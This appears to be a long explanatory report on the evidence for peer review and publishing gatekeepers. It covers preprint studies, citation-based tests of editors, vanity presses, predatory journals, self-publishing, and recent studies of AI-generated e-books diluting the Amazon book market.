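*Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstracts of 184 preprints with their published versions. A main conclusion changed substantially in 17.2% of the papers on COVID-19 and 7.2% of those on other subjects. Most abstracts had only small changes, which might soften or strengthen a claim, and just one contradicted its earlier version. The sample included only papers published by the end of April 2020, which were 3% or 4% of the preprints in the study's pool, and slower papers may have needed more correction.

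Clinical trials are a harder test, because doctors act on them. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19*, found 152 trials posted as preprints in 2021, of which 119 had appeared in journals by October 2022. For 65 of the 119, the preprint and the journal article differed substantially, for example in the outcomes measured, the analysis or the results. The numbers for the main outcome changed in 33 trials, but usually by very little. The conclusion about whether the treatment worked changed in only two. In one, a new statistical method turned a negative result into a positive one. In the other, the researchers withdrew the preprint because of errors in their analysis, and the journal article reported that the treatment had not worked.

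Sterian, Samra and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of the preprints*, found much the same in research on the 2022 mpox outbreak. Numerical results changed between preprint and publication in 32 of 60 papers, but in 22 of these the changes were minor and did not affect the main conclusions. Most of the 25 papers whose quality the team could rate both before and after publication were of low quality both times.

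Defenders of preprints conclude from these small differences that most preprints were sound to begin with, which is why Sterian and colleagues support using them in an emergency. But a paper also changes little if reviewers miss its flaws, and the planted-error experiments suggest that they often do. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations. It also covers only papers that a journal accepted, so it leaves out any flawed paper that reviewers stopped.

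The mpox papers show another limit of peer review. Authors can quickly report their sample size or add a missing statistical test when reviewers ask, but they can't recruit a better sample after the study is done. If a study's design is poor, review can usually help readers only by rejecting the paper or delaying its publication.

Bai and colleagues found some evidence that journals select more reliable papers. They rated each trial's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its design or conduct had distorted the result. After adjusting for trial size, they found that preprints with a low risk of bias reached a journal at about three times the rate of those with a high risk. That ratio compares the speed of publication, so the gap in the share eventually published is narrower. Some researchers may also have given up on weak trials without submitting them. Even so, the study is more useful evidence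 about reliability than most studies of peer review, because Bai's team judged the trials' methods rather than their popularity. Sterian's team saw no clear difference in quality between published and unpublished mpox preprints, but could rate only seven unpublished ones.

### Picking the best papers

Most research on how well journals choose papers has used citation counts, the number of later papers that refer to a paper. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted 62. Of the 946 they rejected, 757 later appeared elsewhere, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*.

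On average, the journals chose sensibly. Papers that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations than those they rejected after review, and papers with lower reviewer scores received fewer than papers with higher ones. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

The journals' rejection of the 14 most-cited papers is weaker evidence than it sounds, though it's often quoted as proof that gatekeepers can't recognise great work. The journals accepted so few papers that if they had drawn 62 at random from the 819 that were eventually published, they would have missed all 14 about one time in three. Still, the editors did no better than a lottery at picking the very best-cited papers, even though a famous journal's name tends to attract citations. Clancy notes in *What does peer review know?* that they did accept the fifteenth. Bloom adds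 that editors at *The BMJ* look for work that could change clinical practice and interest a broad readership, rather than papers that others will cite. Some of the 12 desk rejections may therefore have been right for the journal.

Economics offers a larger and cleaner test, because economists often circulate drafts before publication and people cite them whether or not a journal accepts them. Card and DellaVigna (2017), in *What do Editors Maximize?*, studied about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. Papers that all the referees wanted to advance received many times more citations than papers they all wanted to reject outright. Editors' own judgment also predicted citations. Among rejected papers, those that editors had sent to referees collected roughly 80% more citations than those rejected without review. None of these papers appeared in the journal that rejected them,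 so publication there can't explain the difference.

Card and DellaVigna also found that journals consistently departed from picking the papers with the best prospects. Papers by authors with eight recent publications got two to three times as many citations as papers that referees had rated similarly by authors with none. Either referees were harder on established authors, or other economists cited famous names more than their work deserved. To find out which, Card and DellaVigna showed specialists pairs of published papers and asked how many citations each deserved relative to the other. The specialists' answers favoured the well-published authors only 2% less than the actual citation counts did. Card and DellaVigna concluded that referees and editors held established authors to a higher standard.

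In ecology, *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (Paine and Fox, 2018) surveyed researchers who had published in 146 journals, asking where they had first submitted their papers. Only 3.8% of rejected papers got more citations than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them. Paine and Fox acknowledge that this figure overstates how well journals choose papers, because rejected papers come out later, usually in less prominent journals, and researchers tend to cite prominent journals more. They therefore also compared rejected papers with others in the journals that eventually published them. Papers that moved to a journal of similar standing still got about 16% fewer citations than papers first submitted there.

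### What a citation count can't tell you

Citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, and a false paper can be cited often. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, and retracted it in 2010. According to Houghton, it had 643 citations before the retraction and 820 after it. Some researchers cited it to refute it, but those citations count the same as citations from researchers who relied on it. If editors were judged only by how well they predicted citations, accepting this paper would count as a success.

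The survey by Card and DellaVigna only partly solves this problem. Specialists' opinions of a paper lined up with its citations, which eases the worry that citations only follow fame. But specialists can share a mistaken belief, so most of these studies still measure popularity among experts rather than reliability.

Reviewers may not be trying to predict citations. Clancy describes a study of 167 articles that the *American Sociological Review* published in the 1970s, in which reviewers' scores had no significant relationship with later citations. The reviewers had written mostly about their general impression, the soundness of the argument and particular faults, and seldom about the importance of the topic. Their scores might have been a good guide to soundness without predicting citations.

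### Would another set of reviewers agree?

Another way to test peer review is to have two separate committees review the same papers, as NeurIPS did in the two experiments mentioned earlier. In 2014 and again in 2021, the conference gave both committees about a tenth of its submissions, and they disagreed about roughly a quarter of those papers each time. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. NeurIPS accepts around a quarter of submissions, so committees choosing at random would have rejected about three-quarters of each other's choices. The real committees were about a third of the way from random selection to perfect agreement.

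Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later checked how often the papers had been cited. Rejected papers with higher review scores collected more citations, but scores and citations were unrelated among accepted papers. They concluded that the reviewing was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones, which fits what Siler and colleagues found in medicine.

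Editors' personal interests, one possible source of this randomness, don't seem to matter much to which topics top biomedical journals publish. *How Important Is Editorial Gatekeeping?* (Krieger, Myers and Stern, 2025) found that journals publish more work on topics close to their editors' own research, but the effect was tiny compared with those of each journal's mission and the general supply of and demand for work on each topic. The study looked only at topics, though, and an editor may still judge papers on the same topic unevenly.

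### A rejected paper usually finds another journal

Even a good decision to reject a paper has a limited effect, because the authors can submit it to another journal. About 80% of the papers that the three medical journals rejected were eventually published. *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) tracked papers rejected by the *Journal of Human Resources*, a leading economics journal, and found that about 60% were published elsewhere. In Martyn's dialogue, the editor tells Socrates that a persistent author will very probably find a journal.

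The invented publisher from the first section, which passed 80% of its 300 sound manuscripts and 20% of its 700 unsound ones, can illustrate how resubmission affects filtering. Suppose every journal in a field has these same pass rates, each judges independently, and authors keep resubmitting rejected manuscripts unchanged.

| Journals each author is willing to try | Sound papers published | Unsound papers published | Share of published papers that are sound |
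|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| 2 | 288 | 252 | 53% |
| 3 | 298 | 342 | 47% |
| 4 | 300 | 413 | 42% |

Almost every sound paper gets published by the second or third attempt, so further attempts mostly help the unsound ones. Real authors are less persistent than this assumes, and many improve their papers between attempts. A reader who knows which journals are strict can also still learn something from the journal's name. But from the label "peer-reviewed" alone, a reader can learn only that at least one journal accepted the paper, not how many rejected it.

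In Paine and Fox's survey, each rejection also delayed publication by an average of 234 days. Resubmission takes up reviewers' time too, since each new journal usually finds its own reviewers, who start again without seeing the earlier reports.

### Do authors take more care because reviewers are waiting?

Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the medical journal *JAMA*, said that if peer review were a drug, it would never get onto the market, and Houghton quotes him with approval. But drug trials include patients who don't take the drug, and very few scientists write without expecting review, so there is little to compare reviewed work against. This is the best objection to all the evidence so far. If researchers run extra checks and tone down their claims because they know that referees will read the paper, then much of the benefit of review comes before the manuscript is submitted, and a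 referee who finds nothing to correct may be evidence that review is working.

None of these studies can detect that effect. The planted-error experiments measured which errors reviewers notice, not which ones authors avoid. In the preprint comparisons, even the preprints were already written for referees. Authors usually post a preprint when they submit it to a journal or shortly before, as Carneiro and colleagues point out. The small difference between the preprint and published versions therefore shows the effect of going through review, but not of anything authors did in expectation of it.

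There seems to be no direct test of whether the prospect of review makes papers more accurate, and one would be hard to run. *The present and future of peer review* (2025) lists the obstacles to randomised trials of reviewing: journals and authors have to agree to take part, those who agree may be unusual, and people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Even a trial that randomly assigned incoming manuscripts to be reviewed or not would miss this effect, because the authors would already have finished writing. Researchers would have to tell authors, before a study began, whether it would be reviewed.

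The closest evidence, from Brodeur and colleagues, shows that authors respond to what they expect from reviewers, though not always in ways that help readers. Economists usually treat a result as statistically significant if a result at least that strong would occur by chance less than 5% or 10% of the time when there is no real effect. If authors reported everything they found, results just inside these limits would be about as common as results just outside them. The team collected 20,206 test statistics from 705 manuscripts submitted to the *Journal of Human Resources* and found a suspicious cluster just inside the limits. The cluster was already there when the manuscripts arrived, although some authors may have adjusted their papers after an earlier rejection elsewhere.

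Editors helped somewhat, because the manuscripts they rejected at the desk had more of this clustering than those they sent to reviewers. But reviewers were more favourable to papers with significant results, and the final accepted papers looked much like the initial submissions. Overall, the process neither reduced nor increased the clustering.

Brodeur's team then surveyed applied microeconomists. About 30% said that in the past five years they had dropped a study or decided not to submit it because it found no effect. The team found some indication that these researchers did so because they thought editors and reviewers cared about statistical significance. About half had at some point reported only some of their outcomes or analyses, and 18% had excluded or recategorised data after seeing how that affected the results. When researchers drop studies that find no effect, the published ones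 exaggerate how often things work, even if every published paper is accurate about its own data.

Referees probably make some authors more careful as well, since most people would rather correct an error themselves than have a colleague find it. But that benefit is still an assumption, while the survey is at least some evidence of the harm. Readers can also deter carelessness. Martyn's Socrates points out that a journal with 100,000 subscribers has thousands of potential critics, and an author who fears them has a reason to be careful whether or not two referees read the paper first.

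### Which jobs peer review does well

Peer review is moderately good at sorting papers. Reviewers and editors can tell, on average, which papers other specialists will value, and weak clinical trials have more trouble getting into journals than strong ones. Peer review also gets authors to report their work a little more fully and clearly. It's poor at finding particular errors, recognising exceptional papers and stopping a determined author from publishing anywhere. Reviewers can't do much about invented data, because they mostly work from what the authors tell them.

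Manuscripts written with AI make reviewers depend more on their weaker skill, finding errors. A language model can fill in a reporting checklist and clear up a confusing abstract before a referee sees the paper, so the improvements that reviewers reliably made are now easy to get elsewhere. Reviewers are left to find the one serious flaw in a paper that reads well, but in the experiments a reviewer found fewer than a third of the major errors in a typical paper.

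## What did vanity presses and early self-publishing show about removing selection?

Before language models could write books, some companies would publish almost anything an author sent them. Vanity presses charged authors for printing. Author mills charged nothing upfront and made their money from authors buying copies of their own books. Predatory journals charged a fee for each scientific paper they accepted and hardly read the papers. Then, from 2007–08, Amazon let anyone sell a book in its Kindle shop without a listing fee. All of them dropped selection but kept some of a gatekeeper's other jobs, so they are the closest thing we have to an experiment on what selection contributed.

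### Why a vanity press accepted almost everything

An ordinary publisher pays to edit, print and sell a book, and gets the money back only if readers buy it. Martin Baron, a former editor at a vanity press, called these firms "risk" publishers because they have to judge whether each manuscript will sell enough to cover its costs. A vanity press had no reason to do this, since the author had already paid the costs plus a profit. *Vanity of Vanities* (Kirsch, 1992), a lawyer's study of the business, quotes Baron's conclusion that such a press would take any manuscript, however bad, unless it was libellous or obscene, so the only check it kept was one that protected the press itself.

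In *Exposition Press, Inc. and Edward Uhlan, Petitioners, v. Federal Trade Commission* (1961), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit noted that fewer than 10% of authors who published with Exposition Press, one of the three leading American vanity presses, recouped what they had paid. A Dr. Cleere paid $2,100 to publish *Hello, Hello, Hello, Doc* and got $242 in "royalties". The court let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, stop Exposition from advertising "40% royalties" without adding that authors paid for the printing.

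Judge Henry Friendly dissented because Exposition's brochures made the terms clear before anyone signed. They even advised authors to look for a publisher that didn't charge, and to come to Exposition only if that failed. This makes vanity presses a flawed test of removing selection, because they largely published books that other publishers had already refused. We can't tell from them how good an unselective press's books would be if it received the full range of manuscripts.

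Vantage Press, which opened in New York in 1949, became the largest vanity press in the country. In 1958 the FTC ordered it to stop claiming that it was selective and that it promoted its books aggressively, according to Writer Beware's *Venerable Vanity Publisher Vantage Press Closes Its Doors*, an article from a watchdog site for authors. The claim about selectivity suggests that customers wanted to be told somebody had chosen their book, since any printer could have made them one for less.

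One of those customers was Frank Stellema, who had written about the illness and death of his son. In 1974 he signed a contract to pay Vantage $5,950, close to $40,000 in today's money. He received 50 copies and had to sell them himself. In 1977 he sued on behalf of about 3,000 Vantage authors. His lawyers argued that Vantage committed fraud by calling itself a publisher, since publishers make books available to the public and Vantage only manufactured them. They avoided arguing that Vantage had broken its contract, which it had drafted very narrowly.

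In April 1990 a jury agreed and set punitive damages at $3.5 million. It found no fraud in the phrase "subsidy publisher", which Vantage also used. Writer Beware describes the outcome as more than $3.5 million for 2,200 authors. But Kirsch reports that the two sides then settled for an undisclosed sum, and that about 700 authors had received a first payment by 1992. The settlement didn't require Vantage to change its practices, and the company stayed in business until it ran out of money at the end of 2012.

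### Why shops and reviewers ignored the books

Vantage's books did little harm to readers, because hardly any readers saw them. Stellema's lawyers calculated that the average Vantage title reached about five of the 15,000 bookshops in the United States. Jonathan Yardley, a newspaper critic for 25 years, wrote that publications promptly threw away the review copies Vantage sent. *Vanity Publishing*, from Wisconsin's consumer protection agency (DATCP), warns authors that people who buy books for resale recognise vanity presses, and that most of the periodicals these buyers read won't review the presses' books.

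Vantage had only one national bestseller in its 63 years, a book about Jehovah's Witnesses that sold 100,000 copies in the 1950s. A shop buyer who refused everything from Vantage therefore saved many hours of reading and probably missed very few books that would have sold. Shops also avoided books they couldn't return if they didn't sell. Vantage's name on a book was therefore worthless as a certificate to anybody in the trade. Booksellers and reviewers still relied on the names of publishers that took risks, so certification survived even though one kind of press had stopped selecting.

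This shortcut also shut out books that deserved a reading. In Goldberg's *iUniverse CEO Speaks*, an author who paid iUniverse to publish a book says that a reviewer at the *Rocky Mountain News* wrote a good review of it, but an editor cancelled the review at the last minute after learning that the book was self-published. Lisa Genova's novel *Still Alice* also began at iUniverse, before a commercial publisher took it on.

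### Companies that pretended to select

In the late 1990s, printers began printing books one at a time, as customers ordered them. This removed the cost of storing unsold stock, and a new kind of company offered to publish authors for much less than Vantage charged. Writer Beware's *Blurred Distinctions* explains that these companies called themselves "self-publishing services", partly to escape the stigma of vanity publishing, and that their prices later rose back to the old levels.

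*Writers Seeks Class Action Status In Author Solutions Suit* (Weinman, 2015) reports that lawyers suing Author Solutions, which owned iUniverse and other such companies, wanted to represent at least 170,000 authors who had bought its services since 2007. That is roughly 20,000 a year, compared with about 500 a year in the Vantage suit. Vantage's high price had probably deterred some authors, as editors did elsewhere.

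PublishAmerica, which opened in Maryland in 1999, looked like an ordinary publisher because it charged authors no fee and paid them an advance, sometimes of $1. But it did little editing and rarely got books into shops, and authors who wanted readers had to buy copies and resell them. Victoria Strauss of Writer Beware coined the term "author mill" for companies like this, which publish a great many books and expect to sell about a hundred copies of each, largely to the authors and people they know.

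In 2004 PublishAmerica said that it rejected 80% of the authors who submitted manuscripts and that it had 30 full-time editors. It published more than 4,800 titles that year. If it accepted about as many books as it published, each editor assessed roughly 800 manuscripts and edited 160 books that year.

A group of authors tested the claim with *Atlanta Nights*, a novel they had written as badly as they could, full of clichés and with one chapter generated at random by a computer. PublishAmerica agreed to publish it in December 2004. It also accepted a manuscript that repeated the same 30 pages ten times. Two hoaxes don't show how often the company read submissions properly, and some of its authors defended it for giving new writers a chance. But anyone who looked through the second manuscript would have noticed the repetition, even without literary judgement.

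A company can also look popular by selling books to their own authors. In 2009 the trade magazine *Publishers Weekly* listed Morgan James Publishing among the fastest-growing small publishers, with sales up 52%. In *Publishers Weekly Highlights Two Vanity Publishers* (2009), Writer Beware suspected that most sales of many Morgan James titles came from requiring authors to buy 2,500 copies. Its *Seven Prolific Vanity Publishers* (2019) reported that authors had to commit to buying up to 2,500 copies over the life of the contract, at the cost of printing plus $2 each.

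### The cancer drug from a lichen

Scientific journals used to charge mainly their readers, through subscriptions. Open-access journals are free to read and usually charge authors a fee for each published paper. This created an opening for companies that wanted only the fees. *Predatory publishing lists*, a review of attempts to catalogue these companies, describes deceptive websites, unsolicited emails to inexperienced researchers, and little or fraudulent peer review.

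In *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, published in *Science* in 2013, the journalist John Bohannon tested how common this was. He invented a paper claiming that a molecule from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells, and wrote a program that made hundreds of versions by swapping in different molecules, lichens and cancer cells. The first graph contradicted the text by showing the same effect at every dose. The treated cells had also received alcohol, which kills cells, while the comparison group had not. In a second experiment, on radiation, the comparison group received no radiation at all. Biologists at Harvard University helped Bohannon make the errors obvious and dull, so that reviewers would see a bad paper rather than a strange discovery.

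He sent the paper to 304 open-access publishers, one journal each. By the time his article went to press, 157 journals had accepted it and 98 had rejected it, so 62% of those that reached a decision accepted it. Another 20 were still considering it, and 29 seemed to be defunct. Only 106 journals showed any sign of having reviewed the paper, and 70% of those accepted it. So about 80 of the 157 acceptances came from journals where perhaps nobody had read it.

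Reviewers mentioned the scientific problems in only 36 cases, and in 16 of those the editors accepted the paper anyway. These 16 cases are the best evidence that the fee mattered. Reviewers often miss errors, as the experiments with planted errors showed, but here they had found them and given the editors a reason to reject the paper.

*Passing the test* (Hackett, Moulton and Raff, 2013), an editorial in the open-access journal *Biology Open*, points out that Bohannon tested only open-access journals, with no subscription journals for comparison. Some of those might have accepted his paper too. *Stress testing journals*, a later experiment, adds that sending out a single bad paper shows little about the scale of the problem or how journals change over time.

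### Do all gates that authors pay for open?

Every journal in Bohannon's test charged authors, but acceptance rates differed widely between the two lists he used. He took some publishers from a list of "predatory" ones kept by Jeffrey Beall, a librarian in Colorado, and others from the Directory of Open Access Journals, which was meant to include only credible titles. Among the publishers that reached a decision, 82% of those on Beall's list accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those in the directory. The journals that accepted it included some published by Elsevier, Sage and Wolters Kluwer, three of the industry's largest companies. Sage's journal sent an invoice for $3,100, though its editor said it could still have rejected the paper during technical editing.

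*PLOS ONE*, which also charged authors, rejected the paper within two weeks of sending it to reviewers. It was the only journal to raise the paper's possible ethical problems, such as missing information about the treatment of animals. *Biology Open*, which rejects about half of its submissions, rejected the paper without review. Two journals from Hindawi, a large open-access publisher in Cairo, also rejected it, according to the BMJ (2013).

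These journals had something to lose by accepting bad work. Scientists pay *PLOS ONE* partly because colleagues and hiring committees respect a paper published there. If it accepted everything, it would lose that respect and authors would have less reason to pay. Vantage's customers mostly wanted to see their books in print and didn't need to impress a hiring committee. Even a risk publisher refuses manuscripts because a bad choice loses it money. So the lesson that selection weakens when authors pay needs qualifying, because this tends to happen when the gatekeeper earns money by accepting work and loses nothing by accepting bad work. A submission fee charged whatever the verdict would not create the same temptation.

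Reputation can fail as a safeguard, though. Hindawi passed Bohannon's test, but in 2023 it retracted more than 8,000 articles, many of them from special issues that organised fraudsters had exploited. Reputation also protects readers only if people can find out which journals deserve trust. Beall took down his list in January 2017. Watson (2017), in *Beall's list of predatory open access journals*, notes that Beall's university called the decision voluntary, while some websites reported that threats of legal action had forced it.

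### Self-publishing without a bill

Self-publishing is older than vanity publishing and has a better reputation. Tolstoy paid 4,500 roubles to have *War and Peace* printed, and Beatrix Potter and Virginia Woolf also published their own work. These authors hired the printer, controlled their work and kept the profits, but they had to find the money and persuade shops to stock the books.

Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP) removed both obstacles. An author could upload a file without paying, and the book appeared in the same shop as everyone else's. Amazon earns a share of each sale, so unlike Vantage it makes money only when somebody buys. This gives it a reason to help readers find books they'll like, but much less reason to refuse the others, because a file that nobody buys costs almost nothing to keep on sale.

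Self-publishing turned out better than Vantage's list might have suggested. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) summarises the two economists' 2015 study of the market, which found that self-publishing greatly increased the number of titles and that many books that began as self-published works became bestsellers. Readers could find these books on sale, try a few pages and leave ratings for others. Vantage had removed selection by publishers without giving readers a chance to select for themselves.

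### Why more books can mean more good ones

In a 2018 study of recorded music, Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel explained why opening a market to work without gatekeepers can help. Nobody can reliably predict which songs or books people will like, and the worse gatekeepers' predictions are, the more good work they leave out. If they could predict reliably, the works they refused would add little.

Suppose publishers receive 100 novels, of which readers would love ten, and have room for 20. Publishers with perfect foresight would accept all ten, so readers would gain nothing if the other 80 were published too. Publishers who chose at random would accept two of the ten on average. If real publishers do twice as well as chance, they accept four. Publishing all 100 would then cut the share of published novels that readers love from 20% to 10%, but raise the number they love from four to ten.

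The new books may also be worse on average than the old ones, because writers who expected rejection now try too. Reimers and Waldfogel deal with this by looking at the book at a fixed rank, such as the 100th best of the month. In the invented example below, books get a score out of 100 for how much readers enjoy them. The scores follow a bell curve, with about two-thirds of books within ten points of the average.

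| New books | Average score | Score of the 100th-best book |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 63 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 66 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 71 |
| 5,000 | 45 | 66 |
| 5,000 | 40 | 61 |

With five times as many books, the 100th best is better than before if the average falls to 45, about as good if it falls to 42, and worse if it falls to 40. Adding many poor books can therefore leave readers with a better choice, as long as the average doesn't fall too far and readers can find the best books. Reimers and Waldfogel apply this test to the surge of titles since 2022.

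### When readers can't judge what they read

"Quality" in this argument means appeal, which Reimers and Waldfogel measure mainly by how many people have rated a book. This is reasonable for a novel, because readers know whether they enjoyed it and lose very little if they give up after ten pages.

Someone who follows a book's instructions for treating back pain and feels better can't easily tell whether the treatment worked or the pain would have gone away anyway. A reader who gets worse may blame the illness. Economists call medical advice a credence good, meaning that buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Ratings don't solve the problem, because the people leaving them can't judge the advice any better and may give five stars only because the author was encouraging.

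The numbers from the novels lead to the opposite conclusion for health guides. Suppose that ten of 100 guides are sound, and that publishers who choose twice as well as chance publish 20, of which four are sound. If all 100 go on sale, a doctor gains because she can pick out ten sound guides instead of four. But her patient, who picks one that seems convincing, goes from a 20% chance of getting a sound guide to a 10% chance.

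The patient is worse off only if publishers were better than chance at recognising sound advice. If they chose health guides only for the size of the author's following, the share of sound ones might have been 10% all along, and opening the market would not have hurt the patient. Most nonfiction got little checking, so readers of popular history may well have lost little. But a health guide uploaded directly to KDP skips the careful checks that publishers gave medical books.

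## What has AI-generated text done to the book market?

Amazon has been selling far more new e-books since language models spread. Most of the extra ones contain AI text, and most of those find few readers. Two studies from 2026 both find this but emphasise different effects. Reimers and Waldfogel, whose test of the book at a fixed rank the last section described, conclude that readers have gained a little. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, conclude that the sheer number of AI books costs human authors money. Both could be right, because one study is mainly about readers and the other about authors, but neither shows whether a book such as a health guide is correct.

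### Three times as many new e-books

Reimers and Waldfogel counted new English-language e-books by searching each of Amazon's 30 categories month by month from 2020 to 2025. About 100,000 came out each month until mid-2022. The monthly number reached about 120,000 by late 2022, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from NBER, the economics institute that circulated the study. By late 2025 it was about 300,000.

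They then picked ten random pages of search results for each category and month, which gave them a sample of 331,360 titles to represent about ten million. They ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of these titles through Pangram, an AI detector.

| Year | New e-books | Share with detected AI text | Share if AI explained all growth since 2022 | Estimated gain to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | About 0% | – | – |
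| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 27% | 0.4% |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 30% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 58% | 7.2% |

The table contains two rough checks on the detector, whose accuracy a later section examines. The detector flagged almost nothing published before 2023, when there was almost no AI-generated text in books. Its later results are also close to what we would expect if human authors had kept publishing at the 2022 rate and AI had produced the rest.

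Growth varied widely by genre. The busiest month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many new travel titles as the busiest month of 2022. For self-help the figure was 5.3, and for health, fitness and dieting it was 1.6.

Some people publish extremely quickly. One author in the January version of the study had 456 titles, with 37 ratings in total. In *AI-Assisted Writing*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Krass mentions Bill Johns, who has put 445 books on Amazon, all written by ChatGPT.

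Official counts were slower to show the surge, because many self-published e-books have no ISBN, the standard number that identifies a book. The number of ISBNs issued fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a count by Bowker, the American ISBN agency, of more than 3.5 million self-published titles in 2025. That was 38.7% more than in 2024 and about 84% of all titles registered in 2025.

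These are counts of titles, mostly e-books. TechCentral.ie's *More than half of new US books now contain AI-generated elements* (2026) turned the Amazon finding into a claim about all new American books. It also reports that print has brought in around 80% of American book revenue for years.

### Who reads the extra books?

Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales figures for most books, so they used the number of ratings each book had received, adjusted to estimate how many it would have six years after release. In an older set of e-books with known sales, the correlation between the number of ratings and sales reached about 0.6 after seven months, which makes ratings a reasonable but imprecise guide to sales.

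Books with AI text averaged 6 ratings, compared with 83 for the others. Much of that gap is because AI books are newer and cluster in certain categories. After adjusting for both, AI books had an estimated 61% fewer ratings. They also had lower star ratings (4.22 against 4.46) and cost about half as much.

Most of the remaining difference comes from which authors use AI. In eight smaller categories where the two economists could follow individual authors, more than 40% of the books by newcomers contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by authors who had published before 2023. Among the earlier authors, the less successful ones were more likely to use it. In 2025, the expected number of ratings in these categories was 78% lower for AI books than for other books, and 29% lower when the comparison was between books by the same author. Both gaps had narrowed since 2023.

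The average new book therefore attracts fewer readers than it used to. But the 500th most popular release in a category and month now does better than the 500th did before, because so many more books are competing for that place. The top 200 show no clear change. The January version found no clear change in the top 100 and improvement among the next thousand. This resembles the last section's example of 5,000 books with a lower average, except that the additional books haven't clearly improved the top of the list.

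### Why the estimated gain fell to 7%

*Consumer surplus* is the difference between what something is worth to a buyer and its price. If you pay $4 for a novel and would have paid up to $10, your surplus is $6. Researchers can't observe what books are worth to each reader, so Reimers and Waldfogel infer it from a standard model of choice, which assumes that books with more readers offer them more value. They calculate the surplus from a year's new e-books twice, once with all of them and once without those containing AI text. For 2025 the difference was 7.2% of the surplus from that year's new e-books, which is a much smaller percentage of the surplus from all books.

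New releases are a small part of what people could be reading, so the model's answer comes down to roughly

gain = (usage of all new books / usage of human-written new books)^(1 − σ) − 1

The number σ lies between 0 and 1 and describes how readily readers swap one new book for another. At 0, the readers of an extra book would otherwise have read no new book. Near 1, almost all of them would have read a different new book, so extra titles add little. The two economists set σ at 0.443, an estimate from their 2021 study of book reviews and ratings. Their results imply that AI books had about 11.8% of the usage in 2025. The ratio in the formula is then 1/0.882, or 1.134, and 1.134 to the power 0.557 is 1.072, a gain of 7.2%. The gain would be 9.8% if σ were 0.25 and 3.2% if it were 0.75.

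In January the same economists had estimated that AI could raise consumer surplus by 24% if the number of releases settled at twice its pre-2023 level, and by 53% if it settled at three times that level. They had no AI-detection data then, so they compared all the books of 2023–25 with all the books of 2020–22. If the number of books had stayed the same, the lower average quality would have reduced surplus by 13%. With the actual increase from 3.6 million books to 6.7 million, surplus rose by 21%.

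To build that larger market, the economists drew books at random from everything released in 2023–25. By the later detection figures, people wrote about 60% of those books, so tripling the total would have meant about 80% more human-written books than in 2020–22, including popular ones. The actual number of human-written books stayed roughly level, and nearly all the growth came from AI books, which have far fewer readers. Once they could tell the two groups apart, they could count only what the AI books had added.

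That doesn't explain the whole revision. The summary NBER published on 1 May gives gains of about 5% and 10% for the comparisons that had produced 21% and 53% in January, with no reason for the change. In the abstract of the latest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) give no percentage and say that surplus rose "only modestly". They also replaced "Quality" in the title with "Usage", which better describes what they measured.

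### Whole novels and their sales

Chakrabarty and colleagues had better data on a narrower part of the market. They randomly sampled 14,419 genre novels, such as romances, thrillers and fantasy, released between January 2023 and March 2026. Nearly all were self-published, and the sample left out books that had never reached Amazon's top 1.5 million by sales rank. They collected the full texts from authors, libraries and Amazon, ran every chapter through Pangram, and matched the books to daily sales records from one of the five largest publishers.

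| Share of the novel's text flagged as AI | Titles | Copies sold | Revenue | Titles among the best-selling 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

These shares cover each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale. The novels in the bottom row, which the team calls books with substantial AI text, sold almost nothing in early 2023 but made up about 20% of the sample's sales by the second quarter of 2026. A few did very well, including one that sold 80,431 copies in a year and brought in $643,000 before Amazon's commission. The 25% cutoff is arbitrary, but it doesn't create the pattern. With a cutoff of 50%, the group would make up 15% of titles and 7.9% of sales.

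AI text looks rarer in this sample of novels than in the Amazon-wide study, where it appeared in 53% of the books released in 2025. The sample goes back to 2023, leaves out books that hardly sell, and covers fiction, where the detector finds less AI text than in travel or computing books. Even so, AI books have about 12% of readers in both studies. The match is partly a coincidence, since the studies cover different years and define AI books differently.

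### The evidence for dilution

Chakrabarty and colleagues use "dilution" to mean that cheap books enter a market faster than the money and attention available for them grow, which leaves less for each book. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of titles with any sales rose to 19.2 times its starting level while revenue rose to 8.9 times its starting level, so revenue per selling title fell by more than half.

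These multiples exaggerate the change in the market. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so very few were on sale in the first quarter. Releases at a constant pace would have made the catalogue 13 times larger after thirteen quarters, but it became 38.3 times larger. Every title in the first quarter was also new, and new books attract readers fastest. By 2026, many of the selling titles were years old.

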